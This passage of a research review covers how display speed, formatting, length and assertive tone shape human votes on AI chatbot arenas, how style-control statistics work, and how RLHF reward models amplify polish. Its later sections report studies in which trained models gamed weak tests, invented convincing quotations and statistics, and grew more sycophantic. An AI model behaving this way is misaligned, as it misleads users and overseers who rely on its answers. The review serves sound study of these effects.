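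The proposed experiment would also ask readers how likely a specific claim was to be correct, before they gave an overall opinion. Some claims would be true and others false. Their answers would show whether the display changes what they believe or only how they explain their votes, which the tags on compar:IA can't show.

### Display pace in the laboratory

Laboratory evidence gives some support to the easier-reading explanation. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine writing with an AI tool. Participants read the start of a text, such as a story or business email, and clicked a button to add a continuation prepared by the researchers. The continuation appeared in one of five ways, matched to the texts at random. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

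| How the text appeared | Words per minute | Comfortable to read | Quality | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 600 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Backwards | 600 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Random order | 600 | −0.31 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

People gave the highest quality ratings to answers shown at the medium pace, which is slightly faster than most people read, although the researchers had expected the display not to affect these ratings. People also found this pace the most comfortable, and many said they liked to read along as the text appeared. Trustworthiness ratings did not differ reliably among the three speeds at which text appeared in the normal order.

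The medium and backwards displays both revealed text gradually at 600 words a minute, so they took equally long, but people rated the backwards text about a third of a standard deviation lower in quality. This suggests that being able to follow the text matters, although some people may have thought the backwards display was a malfunction.

Participants' comments also give some support to inferred effort. One participant said the slow display gave the illusion that the computer was "using more power", which suggested an accurate response. Others described slow text as more detailed and fast text as shallow, even though display speed was not systematically related to the content of the text.

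Zhou and colleagues also cite an early experiment on computer terminals by Tombaugh and colleagues, in which people understood text better when it appeared at 30 characters a second than at 15 or 960. If instant text is still harder to understand today, some of compar:IA's voters may have called replays incomplete because they understood less of them.

Jin and Gong's (2026) result is harder to explain by ease of reading. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people accepted AI responses more readily when the text appeared word by word instead of line by line, because they felt more immersed. The advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content. If word-by-word display worked mainly by helping people understand, its advantage should have been larger then. It may instead hold attention without improving comprehension.

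The effects of pace in the laboratory were much smaller than the penalty for replayed answers on compar:IA. Quality ratings for medium and fast text differed by about 0.17 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of medium-paced text would be higher than one of fast text about 55% of the time. On compar:IA, fresh answers won 78% of decisive votes against replays, and the estimate that counts ties as half a win implies a share of about 66%.

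Differences in how people gave their opinions probably explain some of this gap. Zhou and colleagues' participants rated one text at a time, so differences between texts and between raters could hide the effect of pace. A visitor to compar:IA compares two answers to the same question, and if they are otherwise about equally good, even a slight preference for one display can decide the vote. Visitors were also judging answers to their own questions, while Zhou and colleagues' participants judged prepared text in an imaginary task.

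### How do other arenas time their answers?

Some arenas remove differences in timing by holding back the faster answer. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where visitors compare programs written by two models. The site shows the programs only after both models have finished and both programs have run. Like compar:IA's designers, Zhuo and colleagues worried that visitors would favor the faster model. Their solution should work whether visitors favor the faster or the slower model, since both answers appear complete and at the same time.

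*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach in a tool that offers programmers two suggestions as they write code. Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. Because the tool waits for both models, the slower one determines how long the programmer waits, and programmers were less likely to accept either suggestion after a longer wait. A slow model can therefore reduce its opponent's votes as well as its own. To reduce this problem, Chi and colleagues paired faster models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07. Showing both suggestions together makes the comparison fairer, but the votes, like those on compar:IA, don't reflect the drawback of waiting for a slower model.

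*Chatbot Arena* describes the interface's anonymous answers and voting buttons, but not when or how quickly the text appears, so outsiders can't tell whether differences in display affected the platform's early rankings.

In October 2026, after the period that Chen and colleagues studied, compar:IA's developers fixed the flaw that cut replays' pauses short. A long replay should now take about three seconds, so a 1,500-character answer still appears at roughly 5,000 words a minute. That is close to the speed of the fast display in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and far too fast to read along with. If easier reading explains the penalty, much of the penalty should remain in votes cast since the fix.

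## Does polish win preference votes, and can statistics remove its effect?

Answers tend to get more votes and higher ratings when they are longer, more heavily formatted or more confident. Arena operators can estimate how strongly each feature correlates with winning and adjust the models' scores for it. But they can't tell from votes alone how much of the advantage comes from misled voters, because a longer or better organized answer is sometimes more useful.

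### Raters notice refusals more than factual errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what a single overall rating captures. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 answers on a scale of 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, including refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, false claims, and "inconsistency" (misrepresenting something in the request). Most of the answers came from four language models, and the tasks were summarizing news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things.

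The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in under 1% of answers, so the study could hardly have detected an effect.

Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't notice them. Unlike a refusal, a false claim often has to be looked up, and only the error-checking group was told to use Google or Wikipedia. Checkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Unreliable labels make a regression underestimate how much an error matters, so the true weight on factual errors was probably somewhat higher.

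In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers for errors, and the researchers checked 300 of them more carefully. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
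| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors as the tone became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the rise in their figure from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for assertive answers is much too large to be due to chance, although the researchers were checking answers to test their own hypothesis.

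This experiment doesn't isolate tone, because the hidden instructions also changed what the answers said. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, crowdworkers judged assertive answers to be more accurate even though they weren't. Assertive answers also seemed better overall, with a correlation of 0.68 between rated assertiveness and rated quality.

Asking raters about facts separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't make its claims any less true. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced their judgment of the facts, and a good impression from confident prose could do the same. In *Style Over Substance*,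 Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that the ratings penalized factual errors too little.

### Which features go with winning votes?

Voters still tend to choose longer answers, even though models have changed a lot since 2023. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected blind votes on ten models trained by AI agents. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes in which the two answers differed in length and the voter picked a winner. It won 57% of the time when the two were nearly the same length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

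The most detailed evidence comes from compar:IA, the French arena where answers replayed instantly lost to answers that streamed. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 French-language votes in which the visitor picked a winner. They measured only the text visible when the person voted. The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it was one standard deviation ahead of its opponent on a feature, after accounting for which models wrote the two answers.

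| Feature | Measured alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not reliable) |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not reliable) | 2.4% |
| Length | | | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | 16.8% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes that have every measurement. Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, so it doesn't automatically fall as an answer gets longer. Measures of reading ease added little.

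If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, 11% higher odds give the one with more bold text odds of 1.11 to 1, so it wins 1.11 ÷ 2.11, or about 52.6%, of the votes. On the usual leaderboard scale, that is a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 1.11, or about 18 points. An answer one standard deviation ahead on each of bold text, length and vocabulary variety would have odds of 1.11 × 1.083 × 1.168, or about 1.40 to 1. It would win about 58% of the votes, a lead of about 59 points on that scale.

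The effects behind these averages vary widely. Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange but by only 3.1% when they voted after several, while the figure for vocabulary variety hardly changed. People may rely less on formatting once they have seen more of what each model can do. But visitors choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different questions or tastes. Length also mattered much more among short answers (44.6%) than among long ones (6.3%), as one would expect if voters wanted enough detail but didn't care about length beyond that.

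Differences between models explain some of the raw pattern, since models that format heavily also tend to win more. If the analysis didn't account for the models, the figure for bold text would be 29.1% instead of 11.0%. But these differences don't fully explain the preference for length. Chen and colleagues found that participants in PRISM, the 2023 dataset of rated answers, still rated the longer answer higher when they compared two from the same model.

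### Why is it hard to separate bold text from length?

Longer answers usually contain more bold text, so few votes show the effect of either feature alone. Suppose 1,000 people each choose between a longer and a shorter answer. In 900 of these pairs, the longer answer also has more bold text, and it wins 60% of those votes. Those 900 votes show the combined effect of length and bold text, but not how much each contributes.

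Only the other 100 pairs, where the shorter answer has more bold text, can help separate the effects of length and bold text. If the longer answer wins 50 of them, each feature is estimated to raise the odds of winning by 22%. If the longer answer wins 55, the estimates are 35% for length and 11% for bold text. If it wins 45, those figures are reversed. A difference of five votes in 100 could easily be chance, so the combined effect is known much more precisely than either separate effect.

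compar:IA has so many votes that chance is less of a problem. The 95% confidence interval for bold text runs from 8.8% to 13.6%, though it may be too narrow, because the data don't show when one person cast several votes. The bigger problem, which more votes wouldn't fix, is that answers where length and bold text diverge are unusual in other ways. A long answer with no bold text may be a story or a letter, and a short answer full of bold text may be a list of key facts.

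Each estimate also depends on which other features the analysis includes. The estimate for a feature measured alone also captures the effects of everything that tends to accompany it, which is why the figure for lists falls from 16.8% to 1.7% across the table. Vocabulary variety is nearly unrelated to length, so its estimate is more stable, but that estimate may partly reflect content, such as technical terms, rather than style.

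### How style control works

The method behind most adjusted leaderboards began with AlpacaEval, an automated test in which a language model judges answers to 805 requests against those of a baseline model. The judge favored long answers so strongly that the baseline model's score ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or verbose. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. They then set the length term to zero to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this adjustment, the same instructions changed the score much less, from 41.9% to 51.6%.

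The adjustment also raised the scores' rank correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, though a gain this size could still be chance. Closer agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't show that the adjusted scores were more accurate, because human voters also tend to like long answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* later reported that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures.

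LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adapted the method to human votes. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. The equation for any number of features, k, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … + γₖzₖ)).

Its terms mean the following:

- θ_A − θ_B is the difference between the two models' scores, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.
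- z₁ is the difference between the two answers on the first feature, such as length. It is positive if A's answer has more of the feature, and a value of 1 means one standard deviation.
- γ₁ is how strongly that difference goes with winning. A value of 0.104 multiplies the odds by e^0.104, or about 1.11, which is the figure for bold text on compar:IA.
- The other z and γ terms do the same for the remaining features.

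The analyst estimates the θ and γ values together from the votes. If two answers match on every feature, the z terms are zero and only the models' scores remain. The adjusted scores therefore estimate which model would win if both wrote answers with the same length and formatting.

LMSYS divided each difference between two answers by the total for both. A gap between 500 and 520 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 (20 ÷ 1,020), while a gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts as 0.33 (20 ÷ 60). Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference, so the two sets of γ values are not comparable.

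In the 2024 analysis, length had the largest γ, at 0.249, and no formatting feature exceeded 0.031. Adjusting for style moved Grok-2 mini from sixth place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from sixth to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth. The leaderboard has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025. The site, now called Arena, has also developed an adjustment for sentiment, but warns that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

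The γ values can change from one set of votes to another. Huang and colleagues ran two rounds of voting with models from the same ten AI agents and the same voting interface. In the first, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger values than length (0.17). In the second, length had the largest value (0.39) and the value for bold text was near zero. Each round had about 1,000 usable votes or fewer, so much of this change may be chance. But a small arena's ranking will still depend on which set of values it uses.

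### Has adjustment made rankings more accurate?

On compar:IA, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Among OpenAI's models, gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The site's own leaderboard uses a different version of style control. In July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

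Many people would find the adjusted order more plausible, but that's only weak evidence that it is right. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared compar:IA's rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the unadjusted ranking was 0.72. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for every measured feature lowered it to 0.64.

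The results for six narrower benchmarks were similar. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all six, and the full adjustment lowered it on five. None of these differences was statistically reliable, so the adjustments may have had no effect or even helped a little. But if style control mainly removed bias, the adjusted rankings should agree better with the benchmarks, and there is no sign of that.

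This comparison has important gaps. The narrower benchmarks covered between 10 and 32 models, and the broad index didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, whose positions changed so much on the live site. Benchmarks also measure something different from what voters want. A model can be excellent at graduate-level science questions and still be poor at drafting a letter to a landlord, so a ranking could become a better measure of how well models handle everyday requests without agreeing more with the benchmarks.

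The adjustment may also have removed real differences in quality along with any bias. Models that use more bold text, lists and headings tend to have higher unadjusted ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Adjusting for formatting improves the ranking if voters merely like formatting, but makes it worse if those models really are better. The correlation can't settle which is true, because the ratings come from the same votes that may be biased.

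### When adjustment removes quality

Useful content can make an answer longer. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which can make its answer both longer and better. Style control then attributes some of that improvement to length.

The same can happen with the advice about the wine-stained shirt. Suppose Model A always reminds people to test a stain remover on a hidden patch of cloth, and Model B never does. The reminder makes A's answers one standard deviation longer and is the only reason A wins 52% of their contests. If similar details explain why longer answers win elsewhere, the regression will attribute their value to length. Style control will then remove A's lead of about 14 points, and the two models will appear equally good even though A gives better advice.

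This can happen even though the equation has a separate score for each model. Those scores absorb each model's usual style, so the regression estimates the effect of length mostly from answers that are longer or shorter than usual for their model. An answer might be unusually long because the model padded it or because it added something useful. Style control applies the average effect to every model's usual length, regardless of what that model uses the extra words for.

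There is good evidence that many people want the extra detail. Chen and colleagues searched the written comments of PRISM participants and found that 24% had asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once, compared with 7% who had asked for shorter ones. The search missed many indirect requests, so both figures are probably too low. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when rating answers in later conversations. Their ratings partly reflected what they wanted, and a single γ for length averages over such differences.

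*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases tended to be longer. However, models that ranked higher on preference tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. Adjusting for length might help, but it wouldn't be enough, because a short answer can also be dangerous.

Style control can also leave bias behind because it adjusts only for measured features. The usual four features don't include an assertive tone, which misled Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, or how fast text appears. If two models format their answers identically but one sounds more certain than it should, the advantage it gains from that tone stays in its adjusted score.

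So the two rankings measure different things. In the second round of RSI Arena, a model trained by NVIDIA and the best agent-trained model had nearly equal adjusted scores (1,054 and 1,061). Yet in a final set of 65 direct contests, some of which used web search and didn't count toward those scores, the NVIDIA model won 39 and the agent-trained model won 18. Someone choosing a chatbot for general use might care more about the direct votes, while someone who plans to specify the format anyway might prefer the adjusted scores. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, since the gap between them at least shows how much a model's position depends on presentation.

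### Changing the style while keeping the content

An experiment could randomly show voters either a plain answer or the same words with formatting added, so that any difference in votes would come from the formatting. In 2024, LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for legal work at three standards, from "intermediate" to "excellent", and had 51 lawyers compare the results. The lawyers chose the version meant to be better about 67% of the time, but that version also tended to be longer. The researchers partly separated length from quality by generating new lower-quality versions to reverse the difference in length, and lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. About 66% of the original preference above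 chance was associated with length.

Suppose the better version wins 67% of the time when it is longer, 17 points above chance. Length would account for about 11 of those points and everything else for about 6. If the better version were shorter, length would count against it, and it would win only about 50 + 6 − 11 = 45% of the time, so the lawyers would slightly prefer the version that was meant to be worse.

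This calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. The new versions also differed in content, since a longer legal memo usually covers more points. Yang and colleagues accept that the lawyers may have been right to value the extra points, so the result doesn't show that two-thirds of the lawyers' preference was bias.

It is hard to rewrite a text without changing its content, so a good experiment also has to check that nothing important was lost. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) is a useful example. Four readers each saw one of two rewrites of 20 academic paragraphs, and rated how easy each was to read and how certain its authors seemed. They also restated the main claim and answered questions about information that both versions contained. Their answers help show whether a version improved understanding or was only more pleasant to read.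 Four readers are too few, though, to show how people in general would respond.

Even a perfect experiment showing that bold text wins votes would not establish whether it swayed voters by its appearance or helped them find what they needed. The experiment would also need to include both correct and incorrect answers. If formatting made people like both kinds more by the same amount, it would make them more willing to accept answers but no better at telling which were correct. Some of the votes it won would be justified if it helped people spot mistakes.

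## What does a model learn when raters reward polish?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on raters' preference labels scores the answers a model produces in training, most of which raters never see. If raters slightly prefer polished answers, the reward model can learn this preference, and training can turn it into a strong tendency.

### Why a slight preference can have a large effect

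Suppose a reward model has learned that

reward = correctness + 0.1 × polish,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and polish runs from 0 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a right answer then beats an equally polished wrong one 73% of the time. A fully polished answer beats an equally correct plain one only 52.5% of the time. That is 21 wins in 40 instead of 20, which nobody would notice in a single rater.

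Suppose that the same amount of training could either raise the share of right answers from 60% to 61% or raise average polish from 0.3 to 0.7. The first change adds 0.01 to the average reward and the second adds 0.04. Training would therefore favor polish, even though correctness has ten times the weight.

Once answers are as polished as they can be, only correctness can raise the reward further. Rewarding polish does lasting harm when polish and correctness conflict. If dropping caveats raises polish by 0.4 but makes 2% more of the answers wrong, the reward still rises by 0.02. Sounding confident is likely to create this conflict, since crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues overrated the accuracy of assertive answers.

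A theorem from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, helps explain when polish is cheap to gain. In the early stages of training, the share of answers with some feature changes by about

β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap,

where p is the share of the original model's answers that have the feature, the reward gap is how much more those answers score on average, and β is how hard training pushes. Take a hard question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time, with half its answers polished whether they are right or wrong. Correctness rises by 0.01 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.0099 for each unit of β, and polish by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, about 2.5 times as fast. If the model were right 60% of the time, correctness would rise nearly ten times as fast as polish.

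Training is most likely to favor polish on questions that the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right, because its answers to those questions differ little in correctness. With stronger training, gains in correctness can catch up with gains in polish even on hard questions, but only if the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and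 less often on the others. Optimizing harder strengthens whichever behavior the reward model scores higher, including honest correction.

Models seem to learn style easily. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared models' continuations of the same human-written passages before and after post-training. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of the continuations generated before post-training and 98.5% of those generated after. In eight of 11 models, removing a single direction from the model's internal activity cut the detection rate by at least 73 percentage points, so much of the recognizable style may depend on a fairly simple internal change. But a detector doesn't measure polish, and post-training also includes imitating curated examples, so the result can't show how much of the style comes from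 raters.

### Reward models can exaggerate what people like

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favor surface features more than people do. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For vagueness, the researchers were the judges because the questions required expert knowledge.

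Four reward models preferred the lengthened answer 60.1% of the time on average, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, and people did about as often. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the three human judges often split.

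People dislike lengthened answers, which seems to conflict with blind votes, where longer answers usually win. This is probably because longer answers in an arena often contain more information, whereas these rewrites mostly added words. A reward model trained on ordinary votes can learn to score longer answers higher whether or not they contain more information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have turned this slight preference into a stronger one than people have. But the people who judged the rewrites had not labeled the training data, so some of the gap between their judgments and the models' could be a difference in taste.

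The mix of people asking questions could also skew a reward model. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask specialized questions and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained without information about who is asking may learn to score jargon highly for everyone.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers that both lacked a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, plus some ordinary pairs for structure and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

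| Feature | Change in models' preference for it | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The correction clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the changes in disagreement could be chance, though a worse result for structure would make sense because the reward models already favored structure about as much as people did. The new examples always put the added feature in the losing answer, which teaches a model that the feature is bad, when it may only need to learn that the feature can't make up for a bad answer.

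Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so the correction did little damage to their general performance. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so it is unclear how much its answers would improve.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited correction that subtracts just enough reward to stop training from making an unwanted feature more common. They proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it. The correction needs a reliable way to detect the feature, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

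### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

The best-known experiment on this question used small models that are now well out of date. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against the passage and ten minutes to test a program.

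The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
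|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed on either task, so it explains little of the rise in approval. With the Chatbot Arena reward, evaluators' error rate rose, which suggests that they got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. About half of the answers were correct both before and after training, so if evaluators had only become more willing to accept any answer, their extra mistakes on wrong answers would have been roughly offset by fewer mistakes on right ones.

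The reading model learned to invent more convincing quotations and statistics, and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. This is partly polish, but fabricated evidence also changes what an answer claims. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The models learned to exploit whatever the evaluators failed to check, which didn't always make their answers more pleasant to read.

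In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the experiment. They examined the code and found that the training software cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. In terms of the formula, correctness had almost no weight, and the model couldn't have improved it much anyway.

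Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they gave both that model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept their other changes but shortened the passage again and hid it from the reward model, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Shortened text was also a problem in programming, but a milder one, with roughly a third of the task descriptions cut short. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain on the other two setups or repeat the study with human evaluators.

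Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many developers have to shorten texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check long sources. Such conditions exist, and the original experiment is good evidence of what can happen under them. But it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training makes models misleading, because the one corrected replication found a large gain in accuracy instead.

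### Can a reward model learn from delivery it never sees?

A reward model is trained on the text of two answers and a label for which one won, without information about how long either took or whether it streamed. If delivery affected the vote, and one kind of text tended to arrive in a particular way, the model's scores for that kind of text will reflect the effect of delivery.

Suppose Model A uses headings and streams its answers, while Model B writes plain paragraphs that appear all at once. Their answers are equally good, but voters prefer streaming, so A wins 60% of the votes. The data for training a reward model on these votes shows only that answers with headings win 60% of the time, at odds of 1.5 to 1. The reward model could learn a weight on headings of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, four times the weight on polish in the first example. A developer who then trains a new model with this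 reward will get more headings, even though the voters didn't care about headings.

If the choice of which answers to stream were random, headings would gain from delivery about as often as they lost, and the effect would be mostly noise that more votes could average out. compar:IA's replayed answers were close to this case, because the random draw between fresh and stored answers worked the same way for every model. Chen and colleagues note that the votes would have been unfair to any model whose answers the site replayed more often. They measured only the votes, not models trained on them, so it is still an inference that delivery affects a new model's style.

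Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about the stress raters may be under while they work, which preference datasets rarely include. If stress consistently pushed judgments in one direction, averaging them would not remove the bias, even if every rater worked independently. They offer this as a hypothesis, without data, but the same reasoning applies to delivery.

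Some people train models on arena votes. Termignon and colleagues report that compar:IA's developers surveyed people who had asked for access to its data, and 32% of the 25 respondents said they used it to train models. The license prohibits training on answers from proprietary models and some others, which limits how far any bias in these votes can spread.

Training can also change latency even when nobody measures it. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will make the new model write more, and at 80 tokens a second, an extra 200 tokens add 2.5 seconds to the wait.

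### How much do checkable answers help?

Developers can avoid much of this problem by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests or a proof that a proof checker accepts. This reduces the weight on polish in the formula to zero. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of their stand-ins for human judgment, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

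Automatic checks have to be thorough, though. Wen and colleagues also rewarded programs automatically, but they used only two simple tests per problem, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones.

Many everyday requests have no such check. Termignon and colleagues summarize an analysis of more than 175,000 compar:IA conversations, which found that people mainly wanted to learn something, get advice, write something or look up information. A developer can compare a date or a formula with a reference, but no test can settle whether a condolence letter has the right tone or whether someone should leave their job, so training on requests like these still needs somebody's judgment.

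Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges. The models chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

A model can learn polish even on a task where its work can be checked. A coding assistant might earn one reward when its program passes the tests and another when raters like its explanation. The tests favor programs that work, but the explanations can still become smoother and more confident without becoming more accurate. A user who can't read the code has to judge the program mostly by its explanation.

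## Do users and safety reviewers miss more errors when AI work is fast and polished?

People accept more of an AI's answers when they come with longer explanations or visible reasoning, and that alone can let more errors through. It is much less clear that people become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and some results that seem to show this do not. A further problem for safety reviewers is that AI can produce work faster than they can check it.

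### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are now well out of date. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, and most knew too little about the subject to check the answer.

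The researchers scored how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 again meaning no better than guessing. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

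In a second experiment, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants' confidence in the answers rose with each increase in length. But their scores for telling right answers from wrong ones were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when no reasons were given, and the data provide moderate evidence of no difference.

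However, both scores are close to guessing, so participants had little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in the first place. The experiment therefore can't show how long explanations affect someone who can check an answer. The longer explanations also contained reasons, so the experiment didn't test polish alone.

Participants also trusted answers more when the wording was more confident, although the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right. This probably explains why participants were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, participants did better. Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, perhaps because people can know that an answer is doubtful without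 knowing the right one.

### Showing the AI's reasoning

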